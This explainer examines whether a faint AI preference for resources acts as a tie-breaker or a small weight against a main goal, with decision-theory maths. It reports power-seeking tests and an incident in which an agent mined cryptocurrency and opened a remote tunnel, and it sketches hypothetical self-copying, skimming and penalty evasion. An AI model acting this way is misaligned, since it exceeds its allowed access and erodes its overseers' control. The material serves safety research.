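# A faint preference for resources in an AI agent: tie-breaker or small weight

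## What is a faint preference for resources, and in what two ways can it rank below a main goal?

An AI agent is a computer system that works through a task in many steps and chooses its own actions. Agents write software, run experiments and buy things online, which takes resources such as money, computing power, and access to accounts and machines. A trained agent might develop a faint preference for holding resources for their own sake, in addition to wanting to do its task. The preference could be so faint that the agent just rents a few more processors than the job needs. AI safety researchers worry about it because agents that accumulate resources and access are harder for people to control, and because a weak preference may have larger effects in an agent that can get more resources.

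An agent's choice between plans can be described by giving each plan two scores. G measures how well the plan serves the main goal, and R measures the resources the agent would hold under it, whether or not they are useful for the task. A single-minded agent picks the plan with the highest G and ignores R. In an agent with a faint preference for resources, R also has a little influence. It may act only as a tie-breaker between plans that are equal or nearly equal on G, or it may carry a small weight, so that the agent will give up a bit of G for enough R. Neither score has to exist as a number inside the machine. Today's agents run on neural networks that nobody programs with explicit goals, and "the agent wants resources" is shorthand for a pattern in its choices.

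AI safety researchers usually classify this as power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, access or control beyond what the task calls for. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) tested for it by having leading language models administer a realistic Linux test system. After correcting for bias with human-labelled data, they estimated a rate between 0 and about 5 percent, depending on the model. As a check, they also used prompts that explicitly called for power-seeking, and their method detected it every time. So the behaviour is rare in these models, at least in routine system administration. The percentages don't distinguish between motives, though. A model that keeps an administrator password it doesn't need counts the same whether it expected the password to be useful or just tends to keep passwords.

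### Resources as a means, and for themselves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "for its own sake". A thing has instrumental value if it helps to get something else. For example, a commuter wants coins to pay the train fare, while a collector wants them for their own sake.

Nearly any agent has instrumental reasons to want resources. In the classic account, *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that mature technology could turn matter and energy towards almost any goal, so agents whose final goals have nothing in common would still gather them. He extends this even to an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once the paperclips exist, the agent can use further resources to check, again and again, that it made 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the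 one before, but the agent keeps acquiring resources as long as doing so has no downside for it and no other plan scores higher. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) groups resources with information and cognitive enhancement as ways to increase an agent's power to achieve its goals, which is why "power" is usually the term in the wider debate and "resources" the term in this one.

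The paperclip agent has no R, but every extra check raises G slightly. Its behavior still looks much like that of an agent that prefers resources, so hoarding alone doesn't prove that a faint preference exists.

### Turner's argument

In November 2024 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that agents may come to want power intrinsically, in addition to whatever instrumental reasons they have. The argument goes like this:

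1. People will set up AI systems to finish tasks reliably and on their own.
2. That process strengthens whatever behaviour gets tasks done, and the behaviour carries over to new tasks.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power of some kind, such as a bigger budget, more machines or wider permissions.
4. The agent therefore completes those tasks by gaining power, and training rewards it for doing so again and again.
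5. The circuits that training strengthens in this way may end up pushing for power for the agent's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

If all five hold, the agent seeks power for itself when it can. Turner compares this with sycophancy, chatbots' habit of flattering users. People train chatbots on approval, and agreement earns approval on all sorts of questions, so training leaves chatbots with a tendency to echo the user as well as a tendency to answer the question.

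The first four steps are hard to dispute. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes much the same point about rewards, and adds that developers who punish the power-seeking they can see may end up rewarding power-seeking that is hidden. The argument depends mainly on the fifth step. An agent in training might request more processors and then finish its experiment. The request might come from a computation that amounts to "this experiment needs more processors", or from one that amounts to "get more processors". Both lead to the same request and the same reward, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. Turner makes this point too, and adds that inspecting the agent's methods as well as its results would not help, since the actions match at every step. He would rather base the feedback on the network's internal activity.

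This shows that training *can* leave an intrinsic preference behind, but not that it usually does. Turner has described the last step once as "likely" and once as having "a decent chance", and the second wording fits the argument better.

Turner also sketches how such a drive might look in a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the agent reserves extra computing power for its experiments "just in case", bargains too hard and damages relationships. While making money online for its user, it skims a little into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner says that, apart from the skimming, no single decision is obviously a grab for power, and the pattern is closer to a statistical bias. He rates it as annoying and wasteful but not dangerous. In the strong version, the agent copies itself to other machines in case something happens to the original, and it may write in its reasoning that a backup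 is really in the user's interest. Turner likens this to motivated reasoning in humans. The agent could behave this way without a long-term plot against humanity, and it might even care about people.

### Is this just an instrumental drive?

In the forum discussion of the argument, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that Turner had only redescribed the familiar instrumental drive. Gwern argued that a flexible agent that faces all sorts of tasks should keep some savings and buy a little spare computing power, for the same reason that people buy insurance. The precaution is usually useless but sometimes helps, and an agent without such habits would be a bad agent. Because deliberation has to stop somewhere, a circuit inside the agent might pursue power without working out what for. In Gwern's view, that circuit can still serve a purpose, as a muscle does when it fires on command.

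According to another participant's paraphrase, Turner replied that the circuits just push towards power. He said the desire belongs to the agent as a whole, not to the circuits, and that they aren't carrying out power-seeking that a larger plan requires. Gwern couldn't follow this, and the exchange went no further. Another commenter still thought the drive sounded instrumental, with the agent seeking power too often because power is so often useful.

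Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks what the agent does once the resources stop being useful. If spare processors raise an experiment's chance of success from 0.900 to 0.903, G fully explains why an agent reserves them. If the agent keeps them after the experiment is over, knowing that no more work is coming, G can't explain the choice. R may be a leftover habit or a desire in some richer sense, but for predicting choices it matters only that R affected this one. Gwern is right that a bit of spare capacity is no evidence for R, but it doesn't follow that R and the instrumental drive are the same thing.

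Real cases are rarely this clear. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent called ROME, describes a burst of firewall alerts from the agent's training servers. The agent had diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining and opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside address. Neither act was prompted or needed for the task. The report classes both as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning (training by reward). The logs tie the network activity to the agent's own tool calls, but they don't show what goal, if any, the acts served or whether the agent had any use for the proceeds.

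### Tie-breaker or small weight

Wherever R comes from, it has to combine with G somehow. Let M stand for the highest G among the plans on offer.

Under *exact tie-breaking*, the agent keeps only the plans with G = M and picks the one with the highest R. This is called lexicographic priority, because dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version for any number of objectives, in which a lower-priority objective is used to rank two options only if they have the same value on every higher-priority one.

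The *near-tie rule* loosens exact tie-breaking. The agent keeps every plan with G ≥ M − δ, where δ is a fixed tolerance, and picks the one with the highest R. Setting δ to zero brings back exact tie-breaking. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the same structure for a whole list of objectives. At each stage, candidates within the tolerance of the best remaining one go through to the next objective. They wanted agents that put a safety requirement first and performance second, so they chose the ranking deliberately, whereas nobody chooses R.

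The tolerance is measured from the best available plan, so it differs from a fixed threshold. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller may accept a trip at most 20% slower than the fastest possible one, or may only want to arrive within 30 minutes. If the fastest route takes 10 minutes, the first standard allows 12 minutes and the second allows 30.

Under the *weighted trade-off*, the agent maximises G + εR, where ε is a small positive number. It rules out no plan in advance. The weight ε is the agent's exchange rate, the most G it will give up for one more unit of R.

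For example, a research agent's G might be the chance that its experiment succeeds, and its R the number of processor-hours it still controls afterwards. The agent has four plans.

| Plan | G | R | G + 0.00002R | G + 0.000005R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 0.9000 | 0.900000 |
| B | 0.900 | 5 | 0.9001 | 0.900025 |
| C | 0.899 | 100 | 0.9010 | 0.899500 |
| D | 0.890 | 10,000 | 1.0900 | 0.940000 |

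With exact tie-breaking among A, B and C, A and B tie at 0.900, and the agent picks B for its five processor-hours. C is excluded because it scores 0.001 lower. With a tolerance of 0.002, every plan scoring at least 0.898 stays in, so the agent picks C. A weight of 0.00002 also leads to C, while a weight of 0.000005 leads to B. The switch comes at about 0.0000105, because C scores 0.001 lower on G than B but brings 95 more processor-hours. Anyone who saw the agent choose C from these three plans could not tell whether it was using a tolerance or a weight.

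When plan D is added, the agent with the weight of 0.000005 gives up a hundredth of G for it, after refusing to give up a thousandth for plan C. Its preferences haven't changed, but D offers far more R for each bit of G given up, and its score of 0.940 is easily the highest. The agent with the tolerance of 0.002 still picks C, because D's G of 0.890 is below its cut-off, and it would reject D even if D offered ten million processor-hours. Exact tie-breaking still gives B.

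With all four plans on offer, no weight selects C, because any weight big enough to rank C above B also ranks D above both. Yet C is a reasonable compromise, since no other plan does at least as well on both scores. Tercan and Prabhu note that weighted sums in general can select only some of the options that no other option beats on every score. A tolerance from 0.001 up to just under 0.010 does select C.

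### Why the difference matters for safety

Suppose the developers monitor this agent so that every unnecessary resource grab lowers G by 0.003. If the agent has a tolerance of 0.002 and a plan without a grab would have scored best without the penalty, the penalty deters a grab of any size. If the agent instead has a weight of 0.000005, the penalty deters only grabs of up to 600 processor-hours. If a plan offered a little over 180,000 processor-hours, the same agent would prefer it to plan B even if it had no chance of success, provided the weight stays constant at that scale.

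A small weight is not always more dangerous than a tie-breaker. In Turner's Bitcoin case, let G count the user's dollars and R the agent's own. Each dollar the agent skims subtracts 1 from the total through G and adds only ε through R, so an agent with a small weight never skims. An agent with a ten-dollar tolerance skims ten dollars whenever it can.

A tie-breaker also limits only how much of its main goal the agent gives up, not how many resources it takes. If G depends only on the experiment's chance of success, and the agent finds a way to seize a million processor-hours on a hospital's servers without lowering that chance, it will do so under exact tie-breaking, just as it would under a tolerance or a weight.

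## When do a tie-breaker and a small weight lead to different choices?

The three rules begin to differ when getting extra resources means doing worse on the main goal. An agent using the near-tie rule looks only at the size of the loss in G, while one using the weighted trade-off compares that loss with the gain in R.

### The switching conditions

The default plan is the one that exact tie-breaking selects. Its G is M, the highest available. Suppose a rival plan scores lower on G by a loss L and higher on R by a gain g.

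With exact tie-breaking, the agent stays with the default plan whenever L is above zero. Under the near-tie rule, it switches to the rival when L ≤ δ, whatever the size of the gain. Under the weighted trade-off, switching changes the agent's total by εg − L, so the agent switches when L < εg.

In the four-plan example, one version of the research agent had a tolerance of 0.002 and another had a weight of 0.000005. G was the chance of success, and R was measured in processor-hours. The table shows the largest loss each version would accept.

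| Gain in R | Limit on the loss, near-tie rule | Limit on the loss, weighted trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.000005 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

The two limits are equal at a gain of δ/ε, which is 400 processor-hours here. Below that, the agent with the tolerance is more willing to sacrifice its task, and it makes some very bad trades, such as giving up a 0.002 chance of success to gain a single processor-hour. Above 400, the agent with the weight is more willing. A test that offers only small gains can therefore rank the two agents in the wrong order for a setting with large gains.

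The gain can also be uncertain, since G and R can stand for averages over a plan's possible outcomes. A one percent chance of a million processor-hours then counts as 10,000 processor-hours, and the weighted agent would give up almost 0.05 of G for it.

### How much of the main goal can the weighted agent lose?

There is a simple bound. Let W be the plan that the weighted agent picks, and let B be any plan with the best available G. The agent maximises G + εR and picked W, so W's total is at least as high as B's:

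G(W) + εR(W) ≥ M + εR(B)

Rearranging gives

M − G(W) ≤ ε × (R(W) − R(B))

The left side is the agent's loss in G, and the bracket on the right is the extra R it obtains. The loss is therefore at most ε times the extra resources. This holds for any number of plans and any relation between G and R.

This is less reassuring the more R the agent could get. On a machine that can never give it more than 1,000 processor-hours, a weight of 0.000005 can lower G by at most 0.005. If the agent could get 200,000 processor-hours, the bound is 1, the entire range of a probability, so it no longer rules out any loss of G.

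A ceiling on R can come from the agent's surroundings or from the preference itself. A spending cap or a sealed machine limits what the agent can hold, but only until it finds a way around the cap or out of the machine. The bound on the loss in G can then grow even if the weight stays the same. A preference that levels off is safer because its ceiling doesn't depend on the agent's surroundings. For example, if R is h/(h + 1,000), where h is the number of processor-hours, then R stays below 1 however many hours the agent collects, and the loss in G stays below ε.

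### When a small weight reproduces exact tie-breaking

If the agent chooses from a finite list of plans, some positive weight is always small enough to give the same choices as exact tie-breaking. Write R₀ for the resources in the default plan. For each plan p that has less G than the default plan but more R, work out the price in G of one extra unit of R. The threshold is the lowest of these prices:

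ε* = min (M − G(p)) / (R(p) − R₀)

When ε is positive and below ε*, a plan with less G and no more R than the default plan has a lower total. A plan with less G and more R also has a lower total, because it loses more than ε of G for each extra unit of R. That leaves the plans with G = M, and among those the highest R gives the highest total. If no plan has less G and more R than the default plan, every positive weight leads to the same choice as the tie-breaker.

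For the four plans in the earlier example, ε* is 0.010/9,995, or about 0.000001. Plan D determines this threshold, which would be about ten times higher without D. Adding a plan that scores below M can lower the threshold but never raise it. Whether a weight is small enough to act like a tie-breaker therefore depends on the available plans as well as on the agent. An agent might behave like a tie-breaker throughout testing because every plan with extra resources gave up too much score per unit of resource, then choose differently when a later plan gives up less.

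#### Markov decision processes

An agent that acts over many steps has to choose repeatedly, and the standard model for this is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions. It also has probabilities for the starting state and for which state follows each action, and a reward for each move. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state, or the probability that it picks each action.

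Skalse and colleagues work with a version that has several rewards. With one reward for the main goal and one for resources, a policy's G and R are the expected discounted totals of those two rewards. Policies take the place of plans. There are infinitely many policies, because they can choose actions with any probabilities, but only finitely many that never randomise. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, of these.

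Only those policies matter for the threshold, because randomising yields averages of the scores that non-randomising policies reach, and an average can't exceed the highest score in it. The formula for ε* therefore applies to the finite list, and some positive weight also reproduces exact tie-breaking in a finite MDP. The argument assumes that both rewards have the same discount factor. If the factors differ, as Skalse and colleagues allow, the weighted total is no longer the total of a single combined reward.

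Randomising does matter for the near-tie rule. In the four-plan example, an agent with a tolerance of 0.002 rejects plan D, whose G is 0.010 below the best available. But if the tolerance applies to average G and the agent may pick plans at random, it can choose D with probability 0.2 and B otherwise. Its average G is then 0.898, just within the tolerance, and its average R is 2,004 processor-hours instead of the 100 from plan C. If D offered ten million processor-hours, the agent would take them one time in five. The tolerance reliably stops the agent from giving up too much G for resources only if it applies to each plan the agent might carry out.

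### Linear problems

Many planning problems have infinitely many possible plans, because an agent can divide its money or machine time in any proportion. If every goal and every limit is a straight-line function of the amounts, the problem is a *linear program*. Its feasible plans form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. If the shape is bounded, at least one corner is always optimal, so the argument for a finite list of plans also applies here.

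Sherali and Soyster proved the general result in 1983. For any linear problem with ranked goals, there is a finite number N such that weights of 1, 1/N, 1/N² and so on lead to the same solutions as the strict ranking. With only two goals, ε is 1/N. The theorem doesn't make N easy to find, and Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev (2018), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*, point out that the search can take longer than optimising the goals one after another. They instead use infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number, and prove that these always reproduce the ranking. Exact tie-breaking in a linear problem is therefore equivalent to a weighted trade-off with an infinitesimal ε.

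According to *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025), the weights in earlier results depend on the values of the constraints, such as the size of a budget. A linear problem doesn't need that dependence, so one weight can be small enough for every budget. The edges between corners can run in only finitely many directions, whatever the budget, and each direction that trades G for R gives up a fixed amount of G per unit of R. Any weight below the smallest of these amounts is small enough.

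Outside linear problems and finite lists, there is no guarantee that some weight will lead to the same choices as the tie-breaker. *On the transformation of lexicographic nonlinear multiobjective programs to single objective programs* (2011) reports that earlier work had attempted to convert tie-breakers into weights only in those two cases. No finite weight works in some counterexamples, one of which needs only a single curve.

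### When the first unit costs almost nothing

Suppose the research agent reserves processors on a shared cluster. With too few, the experiment runs slowly. With too many, it spends a long time waiting for the scheduler to free them all at once. At the best number the two effects balance, so a little extra capacity does hardly any harm. If the agent takes x units more than the task calls for, a simple model of this is

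G = M − x²/2 and R = x

The weighted agent maximises εx − x²/2, which has slope ε − x and peaks at x = ε. The agent therefore takes ε units and loses ε²/2 of G. An agent with an exact tie-breaker takes nothing, because taking any amount lowers G. The two agents choose differently for any positive weight, however small.

Under the near-tie rule, the agent takes as much as it can while x²/2 ≤ δ, so it takes √(2δ). In this model, a weight of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.00005 both lead the agent to take 0.01 units. If both parameters are a hundred times smaller, the weighted agent takes a hundred times less, but the agent with the tolerance takes only ten times less. Near a smooth peak, even a very small tolerance lets the agent take a noticeable amount of R.

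Those two parameters match only for this curve. If the loss is kx²/2, where k measures how sharply G falls away from its peak, the weighted agent takes ε/k and the agent with the tolerance takes √(2δ/k).

| Steepness k | Taken with ε = 0.01 | Loss in G with ε = 0.01 | Taken with δ = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

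The loss under the near-tie rule is 0.00005 in every row. The weighted agent takes less than the near-tie agent on the steep peak, but on the flat peak it takes ten times as much and loses a hundred times as much G. The two agents do not differ on the middle peak, so a comparison there alone would miss these differences.

### When every unit has the same price

If the task could use everything the agent has, however, each processor-hour diverted from the experiment lowers the chance of success, starting with the first. Let c be the loss for each unit diverted, with at most X units available, so that G = M − cx.

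The weighted agent diverts nothing if ε is less than c, and all X units if ε is greater. If they are equal, any amount is equally good to it. Under the near-tie rule, the agent diverts δ/c units, or all X if X is smaller. Under exact tie-breaking, it again diverts nothing.

For example, suppose each processor-hour diverted lowers the chance of success by c = 0.00001, and the pool holds X = 10,000 processor-hours. An agent with a weight of 0.000009 diverts none of them, while one with a weight of 0.000011 diverts all 10,000 and lowers its chance of success by 0.1. An agent that uses a tie-breaker with a tolerance of 0.002 diverts 200. If the pool doubles, it still diverts 200, but the agent with the larger weight diverts 20,000 and lowers its chance of success by 0.2.

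The jump makes testing difficult. As long as the loss per unit diverted is 0.00001, nobody can tell the agent with the weight of 0.000009 from an exact tie-breaker. If the loss drops to 0.000008, perhaps because the experiment has become less sensitive to delays, that agent goes from diverting nothing to diverting everything. On the smooth peak, it would have diverted small amounts before larger ones.

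Engineers who build self-driving vehicles have studied the same contrast to reduce computation. A vehicle's planner may rank safety rules above traffic law and traffic law above comfort, with driving performance last. Following the ranking exactly means solving several optimisation problems in a row, 10 to 100 times a second. Combining the goals into a weighted sum leaves only one problem to solve each time. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, worked out when the weighted sum gives the same answer as the ranking.

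Their result depends on the shape of the penalty for breaking a rule. If the penalty rises linearly with the size of the violation, suitable finite weights can reproduce the ranking exactly. If it rises with the square of the violation, no finite weight can reproduce the ranking wherever a small violation would let the planner drive better. The violation then shrinks in proportion to 1/w as the weight w on the rule grows. Because the rule is the higher-priority goal, w corresponds to 1/ε, and the violation shrinks at the same rate as in the smooth example, where the agent takes ε units.

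Hajieghrary and colleagues also checked how long a correct weight stays correct. In simulated driving under 25 rules, no single weight reproduced the ranking at every sampled moment of an episode, and the median weight stayed correct for only one sampling interval. Weights tended to stay correct until the set of rules constraining the vehicle changed. An agent with only G and R has an easier problem than a planner with several tiers, because if one ε reproduces exact tie-breaking, every smaller positive one does too. In a longer ranking, a weight on a middle tier can be too small as well as too large. Still, it is risky to judge an agent's structure from one kind of situation, because a weight that acts like a tie-breaker now may stop doing so when the agent's constraints change.

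### What counts as a small weight?

The size of ε depends on the units of G and R. A weight of 0.000005 per processor-hour is the same as 0.00012 per processor-day, or 0.012 per processor-day if G is measured in percentage points instead of as a fraction. The agent makes the same choices in all three cases, so a weight with many zeros isn't necessarily a faint preference.

In decision analysis, *The double role of the weight factor in the goal programming model* makes a related distinction between the part of a weight that converts different goals to a common unit and the part that reflects what the decision-maker prefers. Its weights also vary with how far each goal has been met. An agent's exchange rate could vary too, for instance if the agent cared less about another processor-hour once it held thousands, but the switching condition L < εg assumes that ε stays constant over the whole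 gain.

The driving weights show that priority can't be read from the numbers alone. Engineers commonly use ratios such as 100:10:1 to put safety above law and law above comfort. When Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated weights that reproduce this ranking, the three tiers had nearly equal weights in nine of eleven types of driving scenario. The tiers still differed in priority because priority in practice depended on how much each violation changed the other scores.

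A more useful measure is ε times the range of R on offer, divided by the range of G. With a weight of 0.000005, a range of 10,000 processor-hours and a chance of success anywhere from 0 to 0.9, this is 0.05/0.9, or about one eighteenth. To get all the resources on offer, this agent would give up at most about an eighteenth of the range in its chance of success. The ratio is the same in any units, but it rises when the agent gains access to more resources.

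Tie-breakers need less information than a small weight does. The near-tie rule's tolerance is measured only in units of G. As long as the agent isn't choosing between gambles, both exact tie-breaking and the near-tie rule use only the order of the plans on R. Replacing processor-hours with their square root or logarithm therefore doesn't change the agent's choices under either rule, but it can change the weighted agent's choices.

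A designer who doesn't know the scale of G can't set a sensible δ either. Skalse and colleagues suggest making the tolerance a proportion of the best available value. With one percent, a best G of 0.9 gives a tolerance of 0.009, and doubling every score doubles the tolerance. The tolerance still depends on where zero is, so adding 100 to every score raises it to 1.009 without changing which plan is best. They also mention that storing values with low precision builds in a tolerance, because rounding removes small differences.

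### A tolerance that applies at every step

So far δ has limited the loss over a whole plan. An agent that acts step by step may instead apply a tolerance to each action, and the losses can then add up.

In the learning method that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the agent estimates a value for each action in each state, which is the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and carrying on afterwards. It then applies the near-tie rule to these values, with a tolerance τ. They prove that, with certain learning rules and some technical conditions, this leads to exact tie-breaking if τ is above zero but below every gap between the values of two actions. They call the condition "quite strong", because designers can't generally know the gaps in advance. Setting τ to zero doesn't work while the agent is still learning, because its estimates for two equally good actions will usually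 differ slightly and it would wrongly discard one of them.

For a larger tolerance they prove a weaker guarantee. In the long run, the agent's loss on its main goal is at most

τ/(1 − γ)

The fraction is the discounted sum of a loss of τ at every step, τ + γτ + γ²τ and so on. If τ is 0.001, the total can reach 0.1 when γ is 0.99 and 1 when γ is 0.999.

Skalse and colleagues show with a one-state example that the bound can't be improved. In a version adapted to resources, the agent can at every step either work, which earns 0.001 towards G, or collect one processor-hour, which earns nothing towards G. When γ is 0.99, working forever is worth 0.1 in total, and collecting once and then working forever is worth 0.099. A tolerance of 0.001 allows this difference, so the agent collects. It faces the same choice at the next step and collects again. Each time, the agent compares the options as if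 it will work from the next step on, but it never does. It ends up with a G of zero, a loss of 0.1, although each comparison showed a loss of only 0.001.

The tolerance of 0.001 allows the agent to collect a discounted total of 100 processor-hours if it applies at every step, but only one if it applies to the policy as a whole. The weighted agent makes the same choice whether it evaluates one action at a time or the whole policy, provided that both rewards share a discount factor. It collects at every step if ε is above 0.001 per processor-hour and never if ε is below that.

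## Are these ways of ranking consistent, and can one score express them?

An agent that applies a tolerance at every step can end up with a result it would have rejected at the start. Decision theorists' standard check for this kind of problem is a set of four axioms based on work John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The weighted trade-off satisfies all four. Exact tie-breaking violates only continuity, which is probably the easiest to do without. The near-tie rule violates others, which can leave the agent much worse off.

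### The four axioms

The axioms are about *lotteries*, which are options with known probabilities of various outcomes. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, it ranks p at least as high as r.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers p to q, it still does when the same coin toss might replace either of them with the same third lottery.
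- *Continuity*: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when it ranks lotteries by the average of a single score, called utility. G + εR is such a score, as long as a lottery's G and R are averages over its outcomes.

In the earlier example, plans A, B and C have G and R values of (0.900, 0), (0.900, 5) and (0.899, 100). An exact tie-breaker prefers B to A and A to C. Suppose it can also choose a lottery that gives B with probability α and C otherwise. The lottery's average G is 0.899 + 0.001α, which is below 0.900 unless α is 1. The agent therefore prefers A even if the chance of getting C is one in a billion, but prefers the lottery if that chance is zero. No α makes it indifferent between the two, so continuity fails. The agent with a weight of 0.000005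 has no such jump, and is indifferent when α is 20/21, about 0.952.

Exact tie-breaking satisfies the other three axioms. The agent can compare any two pairs of scores, and a dictionary order has no cycles. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the differences in G and R but doesn't change their signs, so independence holds.

### A list of scores instead of one

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that an agent that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms still ranks lotteries by average utility, but its utility is a list of numbers compared in dictionary order. For an agent with an exact tie-breaker, the list is (G, R).

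Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, sketch a proof for a finite number n of outcomes. Each lottery is a point with n − 1 coordinates, because the last probability follows from the others. Each pair in which the agent prefers p to q gives an arrow from q to p. The axioms guarantee that some linear score never falls along any of these arrows and rises along at least one. This score becomes the first entry in a list. Any arrows along which it stays the same are ties, and applying the same step to them gives the second entry. Each round leaves fewer dimensions, so the list has at most n − 1 entries. With infinitely many outcomes, the list may never end unless a further axiom rules that out.

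The list isn't unique, because adding any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, (G, R) and (G, R − 1000G) describe the same agent, since the second entry matters only between plans with equal G, for which 1000G is also equal. We can learn from an exact tie-breaker's choices which resources it prefers among plans with equal G, but not how it would compare resources across different levels of G.

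It isn't obvious that a rational agent must satisfy continuity. Blume and colleagues cite the complaint that theorists may have assumed it more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour. They also describe a sensible investor who violates it by first minimising the chance of bankruptcy and then maximising expected wealth among equally safe portfolios. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* points out that, under continuity, someone who prefers green socks to red ones would have to accept some small risk to their own immortality to get the green pair. The post argues that refusing isn't irrational, which seems right.

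### Why one number may not be enough

Continuity matters for scores that average properly over lotteries. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that, even without this averaging property, no formula can turn G and R into a single number that ranks plans as exact tie-breaking does if G can take any value in a continuous range.

Suppose a single score could express the tie-breaker ranking. At each level of G, the plan with R = 1 must score higher than the plan with R = 0, leaving a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different levels of G can't overlap, because every plan with more G must score above every plan with less. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But if G varies over a continuous range, it has more levels than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

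The result depends on the number system. Rizza (2015) shows that single-number scores for this ranking exist in number systems that extend the real numbers. A score with the infinitesimal weight from linear programming is an example. A real number is also enough on a computer that stores G and R with limited precision, because only finitely many pairs of values exist.

A small enough ordinary weight reproduces exact tie-breaking when the agent picks the best plan from a finite list, but no weight does so when the agent ranks all possible lotteries over those plans. A weight of 0.0000005 is below the threshold for the four-plan example, so the agent picks B, as a tie-breaker would. But if B is unavailable and the agent must choose between A and a lottery with a 99.8 percent chance of B and a 0.2 percent chance of C, it takes the lottery, while the tie-breaker takes A. With a smaller weight,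 the same disagreement occurs for a lottery with a smaller chance of C.

### Decisions over many steps

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extend Hausner's theorem to agents that act repeatedly, so that an outcome is a sequence of events. They add an axiom of memorylessness, under which past events don't change how the agent ranks possible futures, except that after a terminal event all futures are equally good.

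They prove that such an agent has a list of rewards for each event, and that the value of a sequence builds up step by step. With two entries, the value of an event followed by a future is

- main goal: r₁ + a × (future main-goal value)
- resources: r₂ + b × (future main-goal value) + c × (future resource value)

The multipliers a and c are positive unless the event is final, and b can have any sign. The future main-goal value can affect the resource entry, but the future resource value never affects the main-goal entry, so the main goal keeps its priority over time. With one more assumption about timing, the multipliers reduce to a single ordinary discount factor.

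Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that every finite problem of this kind has a best policy if the multipliers a and c stay below 1. This policy is *stationary* (it depends only on the current state), never needs to randomise, and is best from every starting state. Ordinary one-reward problems have the same properties, so an agent with an exact tie-breaker is no harder to describe as a planner than an agent with one reward.

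They contrast this with *constrained* problems, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping another within a limit. The best policy for a constrained problem may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. The near-tie rule is a constrained problem when its tolerance applies to a policy's average G, because the agent maximises R subject to G ≥ M − δ. That is why the agent with a tolerance of 0.002 could gain by picking plan D one time in five.

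In another comparison, an agent has to reach a target with an unsafe region in the way, and safety ranks above a short path. The lexicographic agent, which gives safety strict priority, walks round the region. A weighted agent, which adds a penalty for risk to the length of its path, cuts through part of the region to save distance. An agent with a limit on risk also cuts through, unless the limit is zero. Strict priority looks best here because safety is the goal the designers care about. If the main goal is the user's task, strict priority protects only the task.

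### How the near-tie rule runs in a circle

The near-tie rule has a more basic problem than a missing continuity axiom. Take a tolerance of 1 and three plans.

| Plan | G | R |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 9.2 | 1 |
| Z | 8.4 | 2 |

Given X and Y, the agent picks Y, because the loss of 0.8 is within the tolerance and Y has more resources. Given Y and Z, it picks Z for the same reason. Given X and Z, it picks X, because the loss of 1.6 exceeds the tolerance. So it prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, which violates transitivity. Neither a single score nor a Hausner list can represent these choices, because both always produce transitive rankings.

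If the tolerance applies to averages, the ranking also violates independence. A coin toss between X and Z has an average G of 9.2 and an average R of 1, the same as Y, so the agent prefers the coin toss to X even though it prefers X to Z.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, developed a theory of preference with just-noticeable differences, in which indifference need not be transitive. The standard illustration is a row of 401 cups of coffee, each with a hundredth of a sugar cube more than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but can prefer the first, with one cube, to the last, with five. The drinker's indifference isn't transitive, but their strict preferences don't form a cycle. Cycles become possible when an agent uses a second criterion, such as R, to choose between options that it can't distinguish on the first.

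Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this combination a lexicographic semiorder and looked for it in people. He offered Harvard students gambles whose chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. After screening 18 students, he selected eight who seemed likely to make circular choices, and six of them did. They tended to pick the larger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when the odds were far apart. But most people may not choose this way. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because of his statistical analysis, and Birnbaum (2010) found very few people who made the circular choices that a related rule predicts.

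### Choosing from the whole menu

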